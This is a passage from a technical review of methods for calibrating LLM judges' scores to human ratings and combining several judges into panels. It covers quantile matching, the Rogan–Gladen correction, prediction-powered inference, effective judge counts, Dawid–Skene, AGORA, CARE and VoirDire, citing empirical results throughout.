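With 32 random anchors, linear matching reduced the distance from 0.70 to 0.51. Fitting a line by regression gave a distance of 0.77, as expected, because regression pulls scores towards the average. Matching the lowest and highest scores was much worse, at 1.11, because it depends on two extreme items. Züfle and colleagues also searched for a set of 32 anchors that worked well across judges, and linear matching with this set gave a slightly lower distance of 0.48. They recommend using linear matching with this set for new judges.

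However, the judges' best rank correlation with the human scores was only 0.32. If the Pearson correlation is similar, linear matching gives an error of about 1.17 human standard deviations per conversation, which is worse than assigning every conversation the average human score.

The same maps also brought judges closer together on 200 new conversations, in which a caller booked or changed a flight with an AI system or a human agent. The average distance between two judges' overall scores fell from 1.44 to 0.29. Calibration thus made the judges' scores comparable, which is useful when different teams use different judges, but the judges remained poor at telling good conversations from bad ones. People had chosen which of two agents handled the task better, and a rule that always picks the shorter conversation agreed with them 65.0% of the time. No judge agreed with them more often than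 that, while individual people agreed with the others 84.2% of the time.

### Quantile matching on chatbot answers

Quantile matching did much better in a larger comparison of 17 methods. *Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) calibrated GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller judges on five datasets with 5-point scales, and tested each map on the held-out 30% of the data. The paper's own method, streaming quantile matching, updates the map after each new human score and only has to count how often the judge and the human graders have used each point on the scale.

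The table shows medians across datasets, judges and criteria. The figures for raw scores follow from the improvements that Subasic and colleagues report.

| Map | Average error | Wasserstein distance | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Linear regression | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |

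All three maps brought individual scores closer to human scores by similar amounts, but only quantile matching brought the distribution of scores clearly closer to the human one. The median rank correlation with human scores, pooled over all methods, was 0.494 both before and after calibration, which confirms that calibration corrects the scale but not the ranking.

Quantile matching probably looks better here than in the essay audit because the two studies measured error differently. Subasic and colleagues averaged the size of the errors, while Sunkavalli squared them first, which more heavily penalizes the occasional large errors that come with a wider spread of scores. Regression is the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid large errors on single items. Quantile matching is better for estimating what share of answers people would rate 4 or higher.

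Calibration also narrowed the gap between cheap and expensive judges. On average across the methods, it closed 84% of the difference in error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5. Much of the smaller model's extra error came from using the scale differently, so the improvement doesn't mean it became better at recognizing good answers. But for Qwen3.5-2B, a much smaller model, the gap to GPT-5 grew from 0.08 to 0.20, though up to 20% of its replies were unreadable.

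### Why each criterion needs its own map

Suppose a judge scores tone half a point too high and accuracy half a point too low. A single offset fitted to both criteria is zero, so it corrects neither error, while a separate offset for each criterion corrects both. Fitting each criterion separately doesn't require more anchor items if people score every anchor item on every criterion.

A shared map can hide this problem. In the conversation study, Züfle and colleagues applied the map for overall success to scores for task handling and for how human the agent sounded. The judges' scores moved closer together on both criteria, but nobody had collected human scores for either, so the level they moved toward could be wrong on one or both.

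A dataset can also mix criteria under one name. BiGGen Bench has a different rubric for each item, and Subasic and colleagues fitted one map to all of them. BiGGen Bench was the only dataset on which no method reached their error target. They recommend a separate map for each criterion or rubric, which is practical for four fixed criteria but not for hundreds that are each used only once.

### What training on human ratings changes

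Training changes the judge itself, so unlike a map, it could in principle improve the ranking. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on their 405 health answers with three open models (Sarvam-M, Gemma-3 and Aya-Expanse). They compared the original models with versions given a few human-scored examples in the prompt, versions trained on human ratings, and versions trained on both human ratings and human choices between answers. The training and test questions did not overlap.

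| Judge | Spread relative to humans | Angle to human scores | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.32 | 87.7° | 0.081 |
| Examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 88.3° | 0.122 |
| Trained on ratings | 1.07 | 87.1° | 0.129 |
| Also trained on choices | 1.08 | 87.1° | 0.132 |

On average, training more than tripled the spread of the judges' scores, bringing it level with the human spread. The angle between judge and human scores barely changed (90° would mean no relationship), and their correlation rose slightly but remained very weak. Results varied by criterion. On accuracy, the trained judges' scores had about 2.2 times the human spread, and on completeness, their correlation with human scores fell from 0.134 to 0.079.

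To see how training had changed each judge, Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted its old scores from its new ones and split the difference into three parts: one that stretches the judge's old ranking, one that moves the scores towards the human ones, and a remainder that does neither. The move towards human scores made up at most 3.5% of the squared length of the change, or about 19% of its length. Stretching accounted for 17% to 30% of the squared length in Sarvam-M and Gemma-3 and almost none in Aya-Expanse. Most of the change had no systematic relation to either the old ranking or the human one.

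The best result, a correlation of 0.184, came from a trained Sarvam-M that also received human-scored examples while judging. Rescaling a trained judge's scores with human anchors never produced a correlation this high. The experiment shows that a trained judge's scores can be spread very much like people's while still ranking answers quite differently. It doesn't rule out that training can improve a judge's ranking, because only one model family had this treatment and noise in the human scores may keep all these correlations low.

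### Correcting an average instead of single scores

Many evaluations need only a system's average score or pass rate, not an accurate score for each answer. These are easier to estimate because errors in opposite directions cancel. After calibration, Nova Lite misjudged 26% of essays, wrongly passing 16% and wrongly failing 10%, so its overall pass rate was only six percentage points too high.

Scoring more items does not remove this remaining bias, so a judge can be less noisy than individual people and still pick the wrong system. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared judges with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems for which people had a clear preference. On 22 of the pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reliably pick the system people preferred, while human votes needed 50 or more on eight pairs. On eight pairs, Claude Opus did not reliably match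 the human result at any sample size tested, and another judge, Luna, failed on 16.

For a yes/no criterion, a correction needs two numbers from the anchor set. *Sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of truly passing answers that the judge passes. *Specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of truly failing answers that it fails. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction from the judge's pass rate $p$. If the true pass rate is $\theta$, the judge's passes consist of correctly passed answers and wrongly passed ones:

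$$p = q_1\theta + (1 - q_0)(1 - \theta)$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after the authors of a 1978 paper:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a system's answers, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.70. The corrected pass rate is

$$\theta = \frac{0.80 + 0.70 - 1}{0.70 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.65} \approx 0.77$$

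The correction is small because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. Of 100 answers, the judge wrongly passes about seven of the 23 bad ones and wrongly fails about four of the 77 good ones.

The corrected pass rate is only as reliable as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the specificity of 0.70 was estimated from 20 failing answers, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90, which would put the pass rate between 67% and 82%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a denominator of 0.2, any error in the judge's pass rate is multiplied by five.

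In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a judge checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the judge's specificity was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. A published corrected rate therefore needs an interval that includes the uncertainty in both of the judge's error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides such an interval and a strategy for choosing anchors that narrows it.

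The formula also assumes that the judge has the same error rates on the anchors as on the items the formula corrects. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimated a judge's sensitivity and specificity from 164 pairs of review comments, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and lists this assumption as a limitation. The assumption can fail badly. In the recommender audit, the judge was wrong on 2.3% of items from MovieLens but on 21.8% of items from Amazon.

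### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids separate error rates and works with any numerical scale. The judge scores $N$ items cheaply, and both the judge and people score $n$ other items from the same system. If $\tilde{s}$ is a judge's score and $s$ a human one, the estimate of the system's average is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big(s_k - \tilde{s}_k\big)$$

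The estimate is the judge's average score plus a correction, which is the average of the human score minus the judge score on answers that both have scored. For example, suppose the judge passes 80% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, the judge passes 79 and people pass 75. The correction is −4 points, so the estimate is 76%.

If the human-scored items are a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. But a bad judge makes it noisy, possibly noisier than the average of the human scores alone. A refined version weights the judge's contribution by how well it correlates with people, and with the best weight it is never noisier than the human scores alone. The $n$ human scores are then worth as much as $\tau n$ human scores without a judge, where

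$$\tau = \frac{1}{1 - \dfrac{r^2}{1 + n/N}}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 human scores and 1,000 judge scores, $\tau$ is 1.29, so using the judge saves collecting 29 more human scores. Unlimited judge scores would raise this only to 33. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a judge if $r^2$ is below 0.2, where the gain is at most 25%. It also advises tuning the judge's prompt on different items from those used for the correction. Otherwise the judge will agree with people more on the human-scored items than on other items, and the correction will be too small.

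A developer who compares ten systems needs human scores for each, since the judge may favour the style of some systems. The Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of error rates for all ten only if the judge makes the same kinds of errors on every system.

### How much human scoring a judge can save

Judges save the least human work when they evaluate the newest models. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds however many items the judge scores. The proof covers yes/no scores, and a slightly weaker version covers graded scores.

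For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge is right on 85% of both the correct and the wrong answers, the judge passes only 78% of the answers and underrates the model by 12 points. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.26, so even with unlimited judge verdicts, 100 human labels give an estimate only about as precise as 135 human labels would alone.

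The limit exists because a model that is better than its judge gives some correct answers that the judge considers wrong. In an extreme case, each question has only two possible answers, and every model correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. Any other correct answer then contradicts the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with 90% agreement can still score one model up to 10 points too high and another up to 10 points too low. Without a correction, it can only be relied on to rank models that differ by more than 20 points. In their experiments on two benchmarks, using a judge more than doubled the value of human labels only when the judge was a leading model and the model it scored was much weaker.

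The result also applies to individual criteria. If 95% of answers pass a safety criterion, the limit holds for any judge that is right at most 95% of the time. More accurate judges can exceed the limit, and a judge that checks answers against a reliable reference may well be more accurate than the model that wrote them.

### How many items need human scores

Omar and colleagues recommend at least 100 items with three human scores each to test whether a judge can replace a human grader. Judges that passed their test with 300 items usually also passed with about 100. The size of a judge's lead or shortfall needed more items to stabilize, especially where people disagreed a lot, but it changed by at most 0.05 between 200 and 300 items. Using 300 items is therefore more useful for comparing judges than for accepting or rejecting one.

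Fitting a map can take fewer items. In the essay audit, an offset fitted on 10 anchors gave an error of 167 points, compared with 162 for 30 anchors and 160 for 100. Subasic and colleagues found that stopping after 200 anchors left the error 5% to 6% above the lowest the same method reached at any point, and stopping after 100 left it about 9% above. These fixed stopping points worked better than five automatic rules designed to detect when the map had stopped improving.

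An anchor set large enough for correcting single scores may be far too small for correcting an average. Judge and human scores for the same essay differ with a standard deviation of about 160 points, so an offset estimated from 10 anchors is typically wrong by 160/√10, or about 50 points. This adds little to the error on a single essay, but it shifts the average of a thousand essays by the full 50 points. With 100 anchors, the offset is still typically wrong by 16 points.

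Criteria that answers rarely fail need the most anchors. If 5% of answers fail a safety criterion, 100 random anchors contain about five failures, which is far too few to estimate specificity. Getting 30 failures would take about 600 anchors.

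## Combining the scores of several judges

Calibration can put a judge's scores on the human scale, but it doesn't improve the judge's ranking of the answers. A *panel*, in which several LLM judges score the same answers, can improve the ranking if the judges make different mistakes. Otherwise, a larger panel mostly adds cost.

### Averages, medians and votes

The simplest rules give every judge the same weight. Suppose five judges score an answer's tone 4, 4, 4, 5 and 1. The mean is 3.6, while the median and the majority vote are both 4. The mean uses every score, so one unusual score can shift it a lot. The median limits that influence but discards information. Majority voting works well for yes/no criteria, but on a 1-to-5 scale there may be no majority. A *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest scores before averaging, is a compromise between the mean and the median, and also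 gives 4 here.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, compared these rules on 100 random panels of five judges. On SummEval's summaries, the trimmed mean had an average rank correlation of 0.558 with the human scores, ahead of the median (0.548) and the mean (0.543). On the chat replies in Topical-Chat, the trimmed mean and the mean did about equally well (0.705 and 0.703), and the median did worse (0.669). Some of the Topical-Chat criteria have only two or three levels, so medians probably produced many ties.

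All these rules rely on errors cancelling out. If each judge is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. This is the reasoning behind the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. But if every judge overrates long answers by half a point, the panel's average is also half a point too high, however many judges it has.

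### The effective number of judges

Suppose $k$ judges have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two judges' errors have correlation $\rho$. The error of their average score then has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1 + (k-1)\rho}{k}$$

The average of $n$ independent judges would have an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of judges*, where $\bar{\rho}$ is the mean correlation over all pairs:

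$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

For nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} \approx 2.18$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent ones.

The correlation in the formula is between the judges' errors, not their scores. Two perfect judges' scores would correlate at 1 even though neither judge made any errors. Measuring errors requires human scores for comparison, and noise in those scores makes the judges look less independent than they are. Suppose nine judges make independent errors with variance 1, and the human scores contain noise with variance 1. The noise in each human score shifts every judge's apparent error by the same amount, so the apparent correlation is 0.5 and the formula counts the nine judges as only 1.8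 independent ones.

### Nine judges worth about two

The figures in the worked example come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, they read two sentences and decided whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and their most common answer counted as correct. The fourth dataset was RewardBench, which contains pairs of answers.

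Kohli sorted the items in the first three datasets into three groups by how much people disagreed about them, and measured each judge's error rates in each group. Kohli then simulated each judge's votes separately at those rates to predict how well independent judges would do.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
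| Panel's majority vote, accuracy | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge, accuracy | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 7 to 22 percentage points short of the prediction. All nine judges were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. "Contradiction" accounted for about half of these shared mistakes, although it was the correct label for only 16.5% of the items.

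Even careful people's errors would be somewhat correlated, because everyone makes more mistakes on hard items. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found about equally hard, the mean correlation fell to 0.06, which corresponds to about six effective judges. Ten human labels drawn at random for each MNLI item were equivalent to 5.8 independent labels. The panel's 2.18 effective judges should therefore be compared with about six, not nine.

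Changing the prompt's wording, the order of the labels or the temperature barely affected the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI and beat it on the other three datasets, but Kohli used the correct answers to identify that judge. The best judge also varied by dataset, with Qwen3-32B first on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first on SNLI and RewardBench. The average judge was right on 67.5% of MNLI items, so the panel did 4.5 points better than a member picked at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a developer who has no human labels to identify the best judge.

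### More judges, and rubric scoring

Adding judges hardly helps. Five of Kohli's judges amounted to 1.96 effective judges on average. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, used 32 judges on the same three language datasets and got only 1.97 to 2.23 effective judges.

The count changes with the purpose of the panel. Li and colleagues also tested how well the split among judges reproduces the split among people. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the average squared distance between the panel's label shares and the human ones, and $J$ the distance expected from one randomly drawn human label. The panel is then worth

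$$\nu = \frac{J}{\mathcal{E}}$$

random human labels per item. The 32 judges were worth 2.3 to 3.8, and extrapolating to an unlimited panel of the same kind gave at most 4.0. Even for estimating how divided people are, a large panel replaces only a few of them.

Kohli's tasks all have a small set of possible answers, and none involves scoring a text on several graded criteria. Kohli notes that correlations could differ for open-ended work. Rubrics also rarely have a hundred human scores per item, so the human reference would usually be noisier and the effective number harder to estimate.

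However, judges do share errors on rubric data. Rao and Callison-Burch collected 84 verdicts in which a specialised judge called Jev was confident but disagreed with the human label. Each of the three general LLM judges gave the same verdict as Jev in 80 or 81 of these cases. Because these were confident errors, the overlap across all errors is probably smaller. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the criterion's text may clearly point to one answer, so every judge gives that answer even when the label departs from the text.

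Errors that judges share don't lower dependability, so the dependability of 0.88 for five judges in the essay audit doesn't contradict these results. On more subjective criteria, Mukherjee and colleagues found that averaging judges' scores reinforced a view of quality that people only partly shared.

### The 2024 case for panels

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made panels popular by showing that a panel of three cheap models could beat GPT-4 as a judge. The judges decided whether an answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The table shows the judges' kappa with human verdicts.

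| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three cheap models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

Verga and colleagues compared the panel with GPT-4 and with each of the panel's members. Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying, incorrectly, that the comparison was with the average judge. The two studies' results are still compatible, because the panel beat its best member by only 0.014 and 0.004 on two datasets, and Haiku beat the panel by 0.006 on the third. The panel beat GPT-4 by much more, but much of that gap came from GPT-4's prompt. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725.

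The panel also cost about one-seventh to one-eighth as much as GPT-4, and its errors varied less from one evaluated model to the next. The differences between its accuracy scores and the human ones had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5. This consistency makes a panel useful for comparing systems even when it is no more accurate than its best member on single items.

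### Dawid–Skene: learning each judge's error rates

An obvious improvement is to give better judges more weight. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, does this without human scores. It estimates a table for each judge $j$ that contains the probability $P_j(v \mid c)$ of verdict $v$ when the true label is $c$. If $\pi_c$ is the share of items with true label $c$, the probability that an item belongs to $c$ is

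$$P(c \mid v_1,\dots,v_k) \;\propto\; \pi_c \prod_{j=1}^{k} P_j(v_j \mid c)$$

The method starts from the majority vote and estimates each judge's table as if that vote were right. It then uses the tables to recalculate the labels, and repeats these two steps until the results stop changing much.

A judge's verdict can carry a different weight depending on whether it is a pass or a fail. Suppose a lenient judge passes 95% of good answers and 60% of bad ones. A pass from this judge multiplies the odds that the answer is good by only 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. A fail multiplies the odds that it is bad by 0.40/0.05, or 8.

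The formula assumes that judges err independently once the true label is known. If the panel also contains a near-copy of the lenient judge, fails from both multiply the odds by 64, though the second adds almost no evidence. Shared mistakes can also make the method underestimate these judges' error rates and give them too much weight. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, less often than a majority vote.

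The tables can also require a lot of data. On a 5-point scale, each judge has 20 probabilities to estimate for every criterion.

### AGORA: judges of unequal reliability

Ahn's method, AGORA, needs only five parameters per judge and criterion on a 5-point scale, because it uses the order of the scores. The probability that judge $i$ gives item $j$ at least score $k$ on one criterion is

$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha_i \theta_j - \beta_{ik})}}$$

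Here $\theta_j$ is the item's quality. The thresholds $\beta_{ik}$ describe how the judge uses the scale, so a lenient judge has low thresholds. The reliability $\alpha_i$ is how strongly the judge's scores respond to quality. A judge that scores at random has a reliability near zero and almost no influence. Doubling $\alpha_i$ roughly quadruples a judge's weight on items near its thresholds. The many-facet Rasch model also separates severity from quality, but it gives all judges the same reliability.

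AGORA estimates reliability separately for each criterion, since a judge that is good at scoring coherence may be poor at scoring relevance. It also learns how the criteria correlate and uses scores on one to improve the estimate for another. This helps when there are few items, but if all the judges share a halo effect, it could carry that bias into the combined scores.

The table shows the average rank correlation with human scores, using either 50 items or the whole dataset. "Drop one judge" means leaving out the judge that agrees least with the others and averaging the remaining judges' scores.

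| Rule | SummEval, 50 | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 | Topical-Chat, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 |
| Drop one judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 |

AGORA beat the mean in at least 96% of the random panels on these two datasets, so its gain, though small, is consistent. On SummEval, dropping one judge provided about three quarters of the gain. AGORA assumes that judges err independently given the item's quality, and Ahn warns that the method inherits any bias that all the judges share.

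### CARE: hidden causes of shared error

Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate quality from other things that move many judges at once, such as length or style. For numerical scores, CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, $\Theta$. This matrix shows which judges remain related after accounting for all the others. CARE splits it into two parts:

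$$\Theta = S - L$$

$S$ is mostly zeros, and its nonzero entries represent direct links between particular judges. $L$ consists of a few patterns shared by many judges, which CARE attributes to hidden causes. CARE treats the strongest pattern as quality and the rest as sources of shared error, then weights the judges by how strongly they follow the quality pattern. A second version handles yes/no verdicts and preferences.

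This needs no human scores, but it assumes that quality affects the judges' scores more than anything else does. If length affects them more, CARE will treat length as quality. A small anchor set can help identify which pattern in the scores reflects quality.

Zhao and colleagues used 11 to 20 small models as judges. On six datasets with numerical scores, CARE's average error was 17% below that of plain averaging. The better of its two versions had the highest accuracy on five of the six other datasets, but the wrong version can do worse than majority voting. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, one version was right 69.5% of the time, majority voting 62.6%, and the other version 54.3%.

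The gains also depend on the panel. In Ahn's test with five judges, CARE did as well as averaging the judges' scores on 50 SummEval summaries and worse on 50 Topical-Chat replies. Five judges may be too few for CARE to detect hidden patterns reliably.

### VoirDire: changing the surface to expose bias

Shin and Sala (2026) prove in *VoirDire* that judges' scores alone can't always separate quality from shared bias. In their simplest model, each score is a mixture of two independent and equally variable causes, quality and a surface feature. Swapping the two leaves the distribution of scores the same, so collecting more scores doesn't help tell them apart.

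VoirDire obtains the missing information by experiment:

1. A program or language model changes the surface of some answers, for example their length or formatting, while trying to preserve their quality.
2. The same judges score the original and the changed version.
3. The method calculates how much each judge's score moved, and which judges moved together.
4. It shrinks the parts of the original scores that respond most to the changes.
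5. It chooses weights $w$ for the judges that keep real differences between answers but penalize sensitivity to the surface.

Step 5 maximizes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top \tilde{x})}{w^\top \bar{G}\, w + \rho\,\|w\|^2}$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ holds the judges' adjusted scores for an answer, and $\bar{G}$ summarizes the score changes from step 3. The constant $\rho$, unrelated to the correlation above, keeps the weights stable. If longer rewrites raise one judge's scores by 1 point and another's by 0.2, the first judge will usually get less weight.

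VoirDire had the best result on 11 of 12 datasets. Compared with the strongest existing method on each, it cut the average error by 7.4% on datasets with numerical scores and raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on the others. It achieved most of the gain on numerical scores with only eight rewritten answers for each kind of change.

The method still needs some human labels to choose which changes to use and how strongly to correct for them. The rewrites must also preserve the quality being scored. Length is a surface feature when the criterion is accuracy, but it is part of what a conciseness criterion measures, so each criterion may need its own set of changes.

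### Can better weights recover the lost independence?

Kohli tested whether weighting the judges could close the accuracy gap between the real panel and a simulated panel of independent judges. Dawid–Skene closed 10.5% of the gap on AlphaNLI, raising accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%. Weighting judges by their accuracy closed less than 1% on MNLI, even though it used the correct labels. No stable method closed more than 11% on any dataset. Weights based on the correlations between judges' errors closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

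The improvements reported for CARE and VoirDire look much larger, but they are reductions in error compared with other combining rules, while Kohli measured progress towards an ideal panel. Zhao and colleagues, and Shin and Sala, also used smaller models than Kohli, with at most 14 billion parameters, which leave more room for improvement. Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit, but didn't test CARE, AGORA or VoirDire.

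VoirDire's biggest gain over plain averaging was on Yelp reviews, where it halved the error. The task there was to match a reviewer's star rating, which is quite different from scoring AI outputs. VoirDire reduced the error by 7% on SummEval (from 0.753 to 0.701) and by 3% on the chatbot replies in HelpSteer2. The main comparisons for both CARE and VoirDire also leave out the best single judge, which beat every weighting method on three of Kohli's four datasets.

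VoirDire collects new evidence by having the judges score altered answers, while reweighting can only use the original votes. Kohli's argument doesn't address this advantage. VoirDire is the most promising of the four methods when judges share a known surface bias, but none of the four can correct a mistake that all the judges make for an unknown reason.

### How many human labels a combining rule needs

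A developer who has human scores can fit the combining rule to them directly. The most flexible rule is a lookup table that gives the average human score for every pattern of verdicts. Such a table can, for example, follow judge A except when B and C both disagree. But it needs an entry for each pattern, and seven judges who each answer "first", "second" or "tie" can produce 3⁷, or 2,187, patterns. If they score on a 5-point scale, they can produce 78,125. A weighted sum needs only seven weights and a constant.

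*A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares simple rules with lookup tables for combining judges' scores, fitting both to between 20 and 800 human labels on four datasets. Simple rules had lower average error in 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and number of labels, and the difference was statistically clear in 11. With 300 labels on LLMBar, a test of instruction following, the mean squared error was 0.186 for the simple rule and 0.203 for the table. On Chatbot Arena votes, the two were almost equal.

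Even with the most labels, the selected tables used only 2.5 to 4.1 of the seven judges on average, because each extra judge spread the labels over more patterns of verdicts. Tables can outperform other methods when the combination of verdicts matters. In an artificial dataset where the answer depended on six judges' verdicts together, the table's error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels grew from 16 to 1,024. With 16 labels, 77% of test items had a pattern that did not appear among the labeled items.

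Zhu and colleagues recommend splitting the human labels roughly 1:2:1 between ranking the judges, fitting the rules for combining their scores, and choosing among those rules. With 200 labels, that means 50, 100 and 50. They advise starting with a strong single judge, an average and one or two weighted sums, and adopting a more complex rule only if it performs better on the last group of labels. The typical anchor set of about 100 items is therefore enough to fit a few weights per criterion, but not to learn complicated exceptions.

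### Choosing the panel's members

People often combine judges from different developers to make their errors more independent, but this helped little in Kohli's study. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all of models from different developers, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also found that mixing model families did not restore independence when all the judges received the same prompt.

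Measuring which judges repeat each other's errors works better. Removing Gemini from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 points. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The replacements were individually weaker, ranking between 15th and 32nd, but the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points and a measure of its diversity rose by 25% to 56%. The gain in accuracy is small, and finding the right replacements requires human labels.

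A judge's model family matters more when the panel compares AI systems, because judges tend to favour answers from related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had a judge from each of four open-weight families choose between answers from every pair of those families, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. No judge scored its own answers. The table shows the share of comparisons that each family's answers won, with ties counting as half.

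| Family that wrote the answers | Judge from the same family | Average of the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

In each row, the answers stay the same and only the judge changes. Comparing one judge's scores across the four families would confuse its preference for its own family with differences in answer quality. By that method, the Qwen judge seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The corrected preference was 3.4 to 8.4 points in every family, and controlling for human judgments of quality did not reduce it.

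Judges may simply prefer text they find predictable. On average, they assigned each token in a related model's answer about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other answers. Accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of model family by 61%, though that doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference.

Panels with one judge related to one of the candidates gave a different result from a panel with one judge from each family in 18.5% of comparisons. Any change of members would change some results. A sensible precaution is to leave out judges related to either system, or to include a judge from each system's family so that their preferences partly cancel. The study covers older open models and choices between two answers, so the effect on rubric scores could be much larger or smaller.

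### Letting judges discuss

Judges can also exchange arguments before scoring. In ChatEval, one of the first such systems, several models with different roles debate an answer's quality. According to the survey *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), this raised the correlation with human scores by about 10% to 16% over a single prompted judge. Some or all of that gain might have come from having several opinions rather than from the debate. Testing whether discussion helps requires comparing it with the same number of judges voting separately.

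In rubric scoring, however, *Beyond Consensus* (2026) found that groups of judges who had to reach a consensus on each criterion matched human scores less well than single judges did. The study tested score sharing and unequal roles separately, and identified the roles as a main cause. For instance, a judge told to look for faults could lower the whole group's scores. The study also reports a downward bias, which calibration might correct.

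Discussion also has a statistical disadvantage, because agreement between judges is no longer independent evidence once they have seen each other's scores. A developer who tries it should save each judge's score from before the discussion, to check whether the discussion moved scores closer to the human ones or only closer to each other.

### What a unanimous verdict shows

Unanimous verdicts are more reliable than split ones. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were correct. On the other items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. A split is therefore a useful reason to have a human review the item.

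When all nine judges agreed, 9.1% of their verdicts were wrong, while independent judges would have been unanimously wrong in about 0.02% of cases. Nine matching verdicts from these judges provide closer to the amount of evidence that two independent verdicts would.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) shows that agreement between judges can be misleading when the judges have little knowledge of the question. LLM judges predicted which version of a product would win an A/B test, an experiment with real users. Measured by kappa, judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as with the real results. Sixteen votes from one judge were equivalent to only 1.9 to 2.6 independent votes.

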